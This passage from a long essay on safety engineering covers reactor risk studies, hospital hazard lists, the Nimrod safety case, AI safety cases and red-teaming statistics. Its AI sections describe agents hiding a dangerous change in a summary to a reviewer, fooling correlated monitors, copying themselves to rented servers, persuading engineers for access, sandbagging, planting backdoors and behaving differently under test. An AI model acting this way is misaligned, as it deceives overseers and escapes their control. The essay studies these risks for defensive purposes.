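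Overall, they concluded that the methods were sound but the uncertainty was much larger than the study had stated. They could not tell whether its figure for core melts was too high or too low. An industry reply, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study's results were most likely too pessimistic, by a factor of 12, but agreed that the error bars were too narrow. Early in 1979 the Commission partly rejected the study.

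### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators. The reactor shut down, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to close, so the operators believed it was shut while cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut them back because an instrument reading appeared to show too much water. About half of the core melted.

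| What went wrong | What Rasmussen's team had made of it |
|---|---|
| The normal water supply stopped | They ranked such disturbances among the important sources of risk |
| A stuck valve let water escape | They ranked small leaks among the important sources too |
| Staff had left valves closed on the backup water supply | They allowed for equipment that staff had disabled by mistake |
| Operators cut back pumps that were working | They ranked human error as important, but largely missed this kind |
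| The reactor came from a third manufacturer | They studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100 |

The team had therefore foreseen most elements of the accident, but not the decision that caused a stuck valve to end in a melted core. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had warned that operators might make an accident much worse in ways that are hard to analyse. They had also complained that the Commission's research and rules took too little account of small leaks, disturbances and human error, even though the study had ranked all three as important. Acting on the study's list would have helped, as would a better list.

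The accident record also contained a warning. In September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a relief valve stuck open on a reactor of the same make, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling in the same way. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve within about twenty minutes. A year later, Lewis and colleagues wrote that if precursors of unlisted accidents had appeared, nobody had yet recognised them. Davis-Besse was such a precursor, but those who knew of it had not passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

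Opinion of the study changed after the Three Mile Island accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits it with "prophetically identifying" key weaknesses behind the accident. This credit is fair for the study's ranking of small leaks and human error, but generous for the sequence as a whole. The accident is also evidence against the claim that the study was far too pessimistic. If the true rate of core melts had been one-twelfth of the study's estimate, one would have been about twelve times less likely to happen so soon. But a single accident cannot establish the true rate.

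Regulators later adopted the method. Bartel lists a new set of plant studies in 1990, a policy statement endorsing the method in 1995 and a 1998 guide to using it in regulatory decisions. The Commission now combines the calculated probabilities with engineering judgement. This is appropriate because the method is better at comparing risks than at measuring them.

### The same system, two lists

Major accidents are too rare to show how much a typical list leaves out. Hospitals offer a better test, because their failures are frequent and researchers can have two teams analyze the same process.

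Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) did this in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, at a London service where pharmacists look after patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group of five used a healthcare version of FMEA. Another five, with the same mix of jobs, used a quicker method in which the group asks "what if?" at each step of the work. Both groups followed the same diagram of the service.

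| | "What if?" group | FMEA group |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Hazards found | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

The lists also differed on serious hazards. Among the hazards it wanted to pursue, the FMEA group gave twelve the highest risk rating. None of the twelve had a full match on the other list, and seven had no match at all.

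Potts and colleagues used the overlap between the lists to estimate how many hazards both groups had missed. Biologists use the same technique to count wild animals. If partial matches count as half, the FMEA list contained 37 per cent of the hazards on the "what if?" list. If its 72 entries were also about 37 per cent of all hazards, the total would be nearly 200, and their formula gives 190. The two lists together held about 110 different hazards, so an estimated 80 were on neither.

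This estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the groups worked independently. Both groups will find the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The shared diagram is a bigger problem because it covered only work under the service's own control, while earlier investigations had found the most serious risks where patients moved between services. Both lists almost entirely omitted those risks. Neither group mentioned needle injuries, and the FMEA group set aside the question of whether patients understood their treatment because it did not fit the procedure. The diagram affected both lists, just as the shared power supply affected both safeguards. Even close agreement between such lists is no evidence about hazards that the diagram excludes.

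In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) had two hospital teams use FMEA to list what could go wrong in the use of two antibiotics, then compared the lists with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common failure in the reports, which neither team had thought of. The sample is small and staff do not report every incident, but omitting the most common failure is a serious flaw in any list.

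The teams' scores were no better. In FMEA, people usually rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. A mild, frequent failure rated 3, 8 and 8 scores 192, and so does a severe, rare one rated 8, 3 and 8. Shebl and colleagues object that the ratings are only rankings. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the products have no clear meaning.

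Some of this disagreement comes from the people doing the analysis and not the method. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier test in which two teams used FMEA on the same process and had only a few risks in common. Comparisons involving STPA have also had mixed results. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied both methods to a car's collision avoidance system and got similar results. Teikari, who reviewed methods for nuclear control systems at the Finnish research centre VTT, reports that in some systems STPA has found faults that the older methods missed. An organisation that can afford two analyses would probably gain more from a second team with its own diagram than from a long search for the best method.

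### Lists of routes to AI catastrophe

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sets out a framework, with a workbook for assessors. Assessors look for hazards by "sampling the hazard space", trace chains of causes forward and backward, estimate the risk of each pathway, and record their reasoning and uncertainty.

Any such analysis finds only a sample of the routes to harm. If two teams work separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many routes both have missed, as it did at the warfarin service. The probabilities are harder to defend. Rasmussen's team could use failure rates for pumps and valves from other industries, yet Lewis and colleagues still advised against calculating absolute probabilities without adequate data. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that evade their overseers.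 By that standard, the most useful results are the pathways themselves and, where the evidence allows, upper and lower limits on their likelihood.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) observes that leading AI companies do not describe in detail any structured way of finding hazards. Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for controlling an AI system that may work against its overseers, and derived a list of unsafe control actions. Using this method, Mylius found causes that a less structured analysis might miss. This is encouraging, but the additional causes may not be important, and there is no accident record yet to check them against.

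STPA does suit the subject. At Three Mile Island the emergency pumps worked, but the operators cut them back because an instrument gave them the wrong idea of how much water there was. An AI agent could cause harm in a similar way. Suppose it proposes a change to a company's software with a summary that leaves out the dangerous part, and a reviewer approves the change after reading only the summary. No component has broken, so an analyst working from a parts list might miss the problem, but one who asks what information the reviewer gets would see it quickly.

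Common causes deserve at least as much attention. If two AI monitors come from the same underlying model, or learned from the same examples, one disguise may fool both. A developer might argue that if each monitor misses one harmful action in 1,000, both will miss only one in a million. As with the tank, a shared weakness that affects both monitors once in 10,000 cases makes the real rate about 100 times higher. It could be higher still if the agent is looking for such a disguise.

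The same applies to the people and programs that write the list. Mylius suggests that a systematic procedure would let language models do more of the analysis, reducing the burden on experts. That would make it easy to produce many lists, but lists from the same model are likely to have the same gaps.

### Whether anyone can know that a list is complete

Lewis and colleagues considered it "conceptually impossible" for event trees and fault trees to be complete in a mathematical sense. The important question for them was whether the analyst could show with reasonable assurance that the omitted routes add little to the risk.

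One way to try to make a list complete is to use broad categories. For common causes, Lewis and colleagues name eight kinds of initiating event: fire, earthquake, violence, explosion, major electrical failure, human error, flood and storm. They thought these causes were mostly known, and that a plant with adequate defences against each would not need a perfect theory of common-cause failure. This works fairly well for floods, because engineers can build for a stated height of water, but badly for human error. Three Mile Island falls under that heading, but the heading would not have prompted anyone to change the light. A list can always be made complete by making it vague, but a vague list gives little help to people who have to prevent accidents.

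Experience can also limit the risk from accident sequences that an analyst has missed. If no core has melted in n reactor-years, one can be 95 per cent confident that the yearly rate is below about 3/n. In 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years in total, which gives a limit of 1 in 100. Rasmussen's figure was 200 times lower, and that difference depended entirely on the analysis, including the assumption that the list had no large gaps. Some of the reviewers thought missing sequences could at most multiply the risk by a small number. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by experience.

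This limit is even weaker for AI, because developers replace their models every few months, while a reactor stays much the same for decades. A safe year with one model is limited evidence about a more capable successor.

In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a discussion among safety engineers, one participant says that some methods can identify all the hazards and that STPA is one of them. The same participant complains that people who use FMEA or fault trees have traditionally had no reliable way to check whether their analysis is adequate. An STPA analyst can partly check an analysis by confirming that the list covers every command in the diagram. But the diagram may omit a controller or a command, and going through its contents more carefully will not reveal the omission.

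### What an incomplete list is good for

A list of routes to harm can be useful even if it is incomplete, because the routes on it are real. Rasmussen's team found that the largest contributor to core melts in one of the two reactors it studied was a problem with check valves, which are meant to let water flow only one way. By 1978, the operators of the affected reactors had dealt with the problem without needing to know whether the list was complete.

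If the probabilities are right, an incomplete list also gives a lower limit on the total risk, because any missing route can only add to that risk. The list can therefore show that a system is too dangerous to run, but not that it is safe enough. Anyone who bases a safety case on the list needs a separate reason to believe that the missing routes are rare.

The gaps in the lists are also a reason to add protection that does not depend on how an accident starts. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside, although its designers had not planned for that chain of mistakes, and at Browns Ferry the staff improvised. An AI agent that cannot reach a payment system or a laboratory cannot misuse either directly, whatever its reasons, so limits on access protect against routes no analyst has listed.

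## Safety cases and the evidence on how well they work

A safety case is a written argument for why a system is safe enough. An approver may have a proof about one policy, a list of hazards and test results, but still lack that argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal use of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. Other industries later adopted them, and by 2014 the safety cases for about three quarters of Britain's military aircraft used the same diagram notation.

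### A worked case

In a safety case, a claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is a record such as a proof or a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose the tank's owners want permission to run it for a year under the policy "fill below 2, otherwise drain". Their main claim is that the tank will not overflow during that year, and they support it with three smaller claims.

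| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The policy keeps the water at level 3 or below | From levels 1 to 3, every permitted move leads back to levels 1 to 3 | The certificate |
| A surge never brings more than one unit a minute | The supply pipe is too narrow to carry more | Measurements of the pipe, supply records |
| The controller follows the policy | The installed program is the one in the proof | A comparison of the two files |

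A reviewer can object to any part of this. If the supply records stop before the spring floods, the evidence is too thin to support the claim about surges. If rain can get in through the lid, the tank may overflow even if all three claims are true, so the argument for the main claim has a gap. Feakins and colleagues found a cruder gap in a published template for AI systems. The template attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument to connect the two.

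The tank's owners have argued from good behaviour. They could instead show that the tank survives each hazard. A single wrong "fill" takes the water to level 5 at most, and a gauge that always reads one unit low takes it to 4 at most. Each hazard is harmless alone, but together they can overflow the tank, because the low gauge lets the water reach 4 and a wrong "fill" during a surge then takes it to 6. A hazard-by-hazard case therefore has to cover combinations too, and 30 hazards already make 435 pairs.

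The owners could also do both, arguing first that the controller is unlikely to depart from its policy, and then that a departure is unlikely to cause an overflow. If the chance of a departure during the year is 1 in 100, and the chance that it leads to an overflow is 1 in 50, the chance of an overflow is 1 in 5,000. But the 1 in 50 has to be estimated for the kinds of departure that are likely to happen. If the most common fault is a relay that sticks on "fill", 1 in 50 is probably far too low.

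### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, writes that an exposed hot pipe ignited leaking fuel. His inquiry, the Nimrod Review, was published on 28 October 2009 with 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

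The Nimrod had a safety case, meant to show that the aircraft was acceptably safe to fly. According to the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the safety case, and the research company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

The hazard list in the Nimrod safety case included the fire that destroyed XV230, as hazard H73, but nobody had assessed it properly. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the finding that BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". H73 was both. Between 30 and 60 per cent of the hazards were neither, depending on how far the two groups overlapped.

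The Nimrod analysts only had to finish assessing a hazard they had already written down, whereas those at Three Mile Island had failed to imagine what the operators would do. The inquiry found that the work had become a box-ticking exercise because of a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of successful flying. Even 30 years without any fire of this kind would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the fleet could expect fewer than about one such fire every ten years.

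According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the exercise also created a false sense of security and diverted resources from managing the aircraft's safety, and consultants' fees for "Nimrod Safety Case 2" alone came to more than £3 million. Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety". Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* recounts that the Review proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that would be short, easy to understand and "home-grown".

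### Confirmation bias and the replies

Leveson, whose STPA method starts by identifying possible harms, thinks the problem lies in the task of showing that a system is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argued that people given this task will look for evidence in favour and discount evidence against, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson proposed assuming instead that the system is unsafe and looking for the ways it could cause harm.

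The Nimrod example supports Leveson's diagnosis of bias better than it supports her remedy. BAE Systems had a list of ways the aircraft could cause harm, but it didn't help because people expected every item to turn out acceptable. A hazard analysis counters this bias only if analysts are free to conclude that a hazard is unacceptable, and if someone is then required to act on that conclusion.

Defenders of safety cases reply that writing the argument down makes bias easier to catch, because a critic can challenge a specific step in an argument but can't refute an engineer's feeling that a system is safe. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. His example is a problem too rare to show up in evaluations but common enough to occur in use. A fault that affects one request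 in 100,000 will probably not appear in 10,000 tests, but it will occur about ten times a day in a service that handles a million daily requests.

Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is what a safety case is for. This is true of a good safety case, but Greenblatt and Leveson worry about those written by people under pressure to release a product.

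A more direct answer is to have someone argue the opposite. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) suggest that reviewers also read a risk case, an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities have already rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That objection applies to the Nimrod Review's proposal, but it gives no reason to think that an opposing argument by a different author would be useless. Such an argument would address Leveson's complaint better than any improvement to the safety case itself.

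There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. In a 2017 report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 publications and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about the claimed benefits of safety cases. Such research can show how safety cases help people work, but not how many accidents they prevent. Comparing accident rates before and after safety cases were introduced is also weak evidence, because governments tend to require them after a disaster and make other changes at the same time. Britain made them compulsory for offshore installations in 1992, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and also moved offshore safety to a different regulator. Accidents would probably have fallen after such a bad year anyway. The strongest evidence is therefore the judgement of people who use safety cases, along with examples of safety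 cases that failed badly, such as the Nimrod's.

### The first cases for AI

In 2024 researchers began to adapt the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Clymer and colleagues gave a procedure that starts from the outcomes that would be unacceptable. The developer divides the system into parts, such as a model and a program that monitors its outputs, then lists the ways each part could cause such an outcome alone, and then the ways several parts could do so together. A tank analyst who followed this procedure would have a good chance of noticing the low gauge and the wrong "fill".

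*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is an example of an argument from good behaviour. It concerns an AI system that learns by debating, in a contest where each side tries to expose the other's errors to a judge. The sketch has four claims:

1. The system has become good at debating.
2. A system that is good at debating is mostly honest.
3. It will not become significantly less honest in use.
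4. The setting in which people use it can tolerate some errors.

The first three claims describe how the system behaves, but a "mostly honest" system can still lie, so the case also needs the fourth claim, about what happens when the system departs from the intended behaviour. Establishing that claim requires examining the setting in which the system is used. A tutoring service can probably tolerate occasional false answers, but one false answer at the wrong moment might ruin a laboratory that relies on the system to check other AI models.

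### Whether testing may stop after one good case

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) consider it appealing but wrong to think that "testing can stop" as soon as there is one compelling safety case. On this view, the purpose of tests is to support a safety case. A developer could show either that a model has no dangerous abilities even without its safeguards, or that the model with its safeguards reliably refuses dangerous requests. Either argument would be enough, so nobody would need to test both versions.

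Bowen and colleagues reply that tests are also useful for planning. Testing a harmless model's refusals shows whether the safeguards work, which the developer will want to know before building a dangerous model. Testing a well-behaved model without its safeguards shows how much harm it could do if someone bypassed them or stole the model. The certificates for the two tank policies lacked this kind of information.

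Feakins and colleagues accuse them of coming close to a straw man. In established industries, they say, a safety case covers a system from the start of development until retirement, and engineers have long criticised cases that go unread. Britain's rules for nuclear sites support this. According to ONR, the nuclear regulator, site licences require operators to review and reassess their safety cases periodically.

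Feakins and colleagues are right about the practice, but a little unfair to Bowen and colleagues, who took only the definition of a safety case from a British defence standard. Bowen and colleagues presented the rule about stopping testing as a conclusion someone might draw from that definition, and they rejected that conclusion. Both groups want testing to continue.

They still disagree about what to test. An up-to-date safety case wouldn't satisfy Bowen and colleagues, because a developer could recheck a model's refusals every month for years and never find out what it can do without safeguards. They want evidence on both the model's refusals and its capabilities without safeguards, even when evidence on one seems good enough for the decision at hand.

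A second safety argument adds less when the first is stronger, and a valid proof needs no second argument. Evidence about AI models is rarely as strong as a proof, so a second argument is worth having, but the two may share a weakness. For example, a model that recognises when it is being tested could perform badly on tests of its abilities and refuse harmful requests on tests of its refusals, which would undermine both arguments.

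### Arguing only at the point of release

Feakins and colleagues also have their own criticism of safety cases for AI, which is that most of them concern deployment, the point at which a developer puts the model into use. Clymer and colleagues, for example, say they focus on deployment decisions. Developers then tend to argue that a model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design. They also test the engine, for instance against bird strikes, but nobody relies on testing alone.

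They sketch an alternative that starts from two hazardous events: a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but has different ones. For each event, the developer describes controls during development, at release and afterwards.

For weapons, the reasoning starts with the training data, which contain too much dangerous knowledge for the developer to remove all of it. The developer trains the model on human ratings of its answers, which reduces harmful answers but doesn't eliminate them, and then trains it to reason about safety rules before it replies. Some risk remains, and a named person must either accept it or pay for more measures. This record is much better than a list of passed tests, because a reviewer can see the purpose of each measure and the risk that remained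 after it.

The comparison with engines is weak because engineers know from physics and long experience which design decisions make an engine safer, while AI developers know far less about which training decisions make a model trustworthy. A careful development process is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an engine. The sketch also covers only two hazards, and Feakins and colleagues concede that it is currently unclear which hazards a developer should include.

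Their treatment of catastrophic risk doesn't quite work either. They say that if the worst outcome is the end of humanity, its severity seems infinite, so even a negligible chance of it looks unacceptable. Their solution is a British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an owner stop reducing a risk when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. But if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth any cost, so the principle never lets the owner stop. Someone has to decide what probability is acceptable before the principle is useful.

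### An objection from the theory of agents

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that safety engineering can be applied to highly capable AI systems before some scientific questions are answered. The engineer first draws a boundary between the system and its environment. If the boundary is too small, it leaves out risks the designer is responsible for, and if it is too large, it makes the designer answer for things nobody can control. The engineer then states the conditions in which people will use the system, usually considering only its intended use. Long argues that these steps immediately raise problems in agent foundations, the study of what it means for something to have goals and act on them.

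If an AI agent rents a server and starts a copy of itself with slightly different instructions, an analyst has to decide whether the copy belongs to the system or to its environment. If the agent persuades an engineer to give it more access, it has changed some of its own operating conditions, and a safety case that assumed they were fixed no longer applies. These problems don't arise with the tank, because its controller can't redesign the pipes.

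Engineers don't need a complete theory of human behavior to assure systems that include people, but they can draw on long experience of how pilots and plant operators behave. Experience with any one AI model is short, so Long's objection is serious for arguments that depend on predicting what an AI system will try to do. It matters less for a claim such as "the agent cannot reach the payment system". To support that claim, a developer needs to know the limits of the agent's abilities, which is hard, but does not need a theory of its goals.

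### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, moves the argument to an earlier stage. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Requiring documents earlier answers part of the complaint by Feakins and colleagues. It also makes practical sense, since a model can already take harmful actions during training.

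*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes in detail the rules on who decides.

- After the training team has written its safety argument, someone else writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team must respond.
- Senior leaders then review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
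- The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety argument and for the response to any incident. Safety also counts in performance reviews.
- Internal oversight bodies can read the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them.
- If a new problem, such as a security flaw, may invalidate the argument, a plan to pause all the affected runs takes effect at once.

The dissenting report is close to what Leveson wanted, because its author's job is to assume something is wrong. The rule on pausing would also have helped with the Nimrod, which kept flying while hazard H73 was still open.

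The vetoes may add less protection than they seem to, because the three reviewers read the same argument and the same dissenting report. If neither document mentions a flaw, all three may well miss it. If they judged independently and each had an even chance of noticing the flaw, all three would miss it only one time in eight. The reviewers also work for the company that wants the run to continue.

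Whoever writes the dissenting report is in the same position, and has to feel free to write it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. They report that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They are parties to a dispute, and a letter cannot establish how common the fear is. But the whole procedure depends on staff feeling free to speak openly, and an outside auditor could investigate whether they do by asking them in confidence.

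### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing arguments of this kind. In an early one, its Summer 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible, and that this also held for future models within a stated scope. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises the argument in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

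SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* describes eight pathways to catastrophic sabotage that Anthropic listed for a later report. For example, a model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, or insert backdoors (hidden ways past a system's security) to help future models that have unintended aims. It might also copy itself to outside servers or manipulate government decisions.

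Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines pathways like these with an argument from good behaviour. Its section on misalignment (a model having aims its developers did not intend) rests on eight claims.

| Claims, in brief | What they concern |
|---|---|
| 1: The models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities | What the models could do |
| 2 to 4: Known misalignment does little expected harm, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts does little expected harm | How the models behave |
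| 5 and 6: If a model is misaligned, safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe | What happens after a departure |
| 7: The analysis of threats is sufficient | Whether the list of pathways is good enough |
| 8: The risk that someone has misaligned a model on purpose is low | Tampering |

Anthropic then assesses the risk for each pathway. This has the same structure as the two-part case for the tank, where the owners argue that a departure is unlikely and would probably be harmless anyway.

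Anthropic considers it "likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in some contexts. It considers this only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is unknown and affects everything a model does. In that case, the argument depends heavily on the third claim. Suppose the chance of such misalignment is 1 in 100 and the safeguards would fail 40 per cent of the time. The risk of catastrophe is then 1 in 250, but if the chance of misalignment is really 1 in 10, the risk is 1 in 25.

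Anthropic gives four reasons for the third claim: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these models, and its tests of them. Two of the four support only the conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if a single mistake would not undermine most of them. The report's limitations include one possible mistake: models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. That would weaken the evidence from these tests and probably from those of earlier models too.

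The seventh claim is the hardest to support because the lists for reactors and hospitals left out so much, though "sufficient" is a weaker standard than "complete".

### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed several of these arguments, with mixed results. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February 2026 report's claim that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this claim, though it may still have been true.

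The August report got a more favourable verdict on the risk itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters even if the risk was low, because a warning threshold is useful only if the company notices when a model crosses it, before the risk becomes high.

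Outside reviewers depend on the company for what they see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR had far more access for its study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Though the reason is understandable, readers can't follow the argument from claim to evidence and have to rely on METR's judgement for the most important part.

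Anthropic also included a review by Claude, its own AI model. Claude may find errors that people miss, but it should not count as an independent reviewer. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review but had not done so.

Timing is also a problem. The August report describes the company's models as of 15 July, and METR published its verdict on the research section 16 weeks after that date, on 5 November. That would be quick for a reactor, but an AI company may have newer models in use by then. A review on this schedule can improve the next safety case, but it comes too late for many of the decisions that depended on the last one.

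## Red-teaming and what a failed search proves

Safety cases for AI models depend partly on red-teaming and other tests in which nothing went wrong. A single successful attack refutes the claim that the system never fails. If a tester makes the tank overflow once, it doesn't matter how many other runs ended safely. But when a tester finds no failure, the system may have none, or the tester may have looked in the wrong places.

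A failed search proves safety only if it covered every case, as the six checks did for the tank's first policy. Red-teaming covers only a sample, so it can find some dangerous states, but the states it didn't test aren't necessarily safe. For example, simulations of the collision-avoidance networks never produced the high-speed crashes that the backward search found.

### What ten thousand clean tests show

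Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of all other uses. The chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean record would be very unlikely, so the record is evidence against large values of p. Statisticians usually rule out the values that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value left satisfies

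(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which also gave the limit on core melts after 300 reactor-years.

After 10,000 clean tests, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure probability by the number of uses. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, the expected number over a billion uses is 300,000. The same test results are also consistent with no failures at all. To show with the same confidence that a billion uses would bring no more than one failure on average, a tester would need three billion clean tests.

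One failure among the 10,000 tests would raise the upper limit on the failure rate only to about 4.7 in 10,000. A single failure therefore changes little for someone estimating the rate, but it refutes a claim that failure is impossible.

### Very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers have faced this problem too. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this limit fails about once in 10 billion hours, so seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

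Fixing faults as they appear helps less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from how much rarer one program's failures became each time programmers removed a fault. They estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults before the program was reliable enough, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Slow systems are an exception. If a program receives one input a day in service and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard takes about 16 months. AI models are closer to this exception than flight computers, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once on stored questions. But Butler and Finelli also point out that someone has to decide whether each answer was right. Nobody can read three billion answers, so another program has to check them, and if it misses some kind of harmful answer, no amount of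 testing will reveal it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a clean test. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing should put the chance of another t clean hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 but only a 1 in 11 chance of another 10,000. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion clean hours must first observe a billion. A person could instead start with strong confidence from another source, such as a very simple design, but then the test adds little to it.

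They also found diminishing returns from repairs. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults show up first, so the remaining ones are rare. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long clean run gives confidence that it hasn't. The same applies when a developer retrains a model after a red team reports a failure, because the earlier clean tests were run on a different model.

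According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while stating that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Testing works well for modest targets. If people can tolerate a harm once in 10,000 uses, 30,000 representative tests without that harm are enough.

### When real use differs from the tests

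The rule of three assumes that every test is an independent draw from the situations the system will meet in use. Testers can break this assumption without noticing. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 questions asked 100 times each, they contain only 100 independent draws of a question, so the upper limit on the share of dangerous questions is 3 per cent, not 0.03 per cent.

Users may also ask kinds of questions that the tests left out. If one use in 1,000 after release is of a new kind, and the model fails on 1 per cent of those, a billion uses would include 10,000 of these failures. Clean tests on the old kinds would not reveal them. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and knew of no way to convert a test result from one environment to another.

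An adversary does more damage to the assumption, because they choose the inputs. Suppose one possible prompt in a million reliably produces a harmful answer. Ten thousand random tests have a 1 per cent chance of hitting such a prompt. But an attacker who finds one can use it every time and pass it on to others, so the one-in-a-million figure no longer predicts how often the model fails. Testers need to know whether such a prompt exists and how much effort it takes to find, and they can't learn either from a failure rate measured on random prompts.

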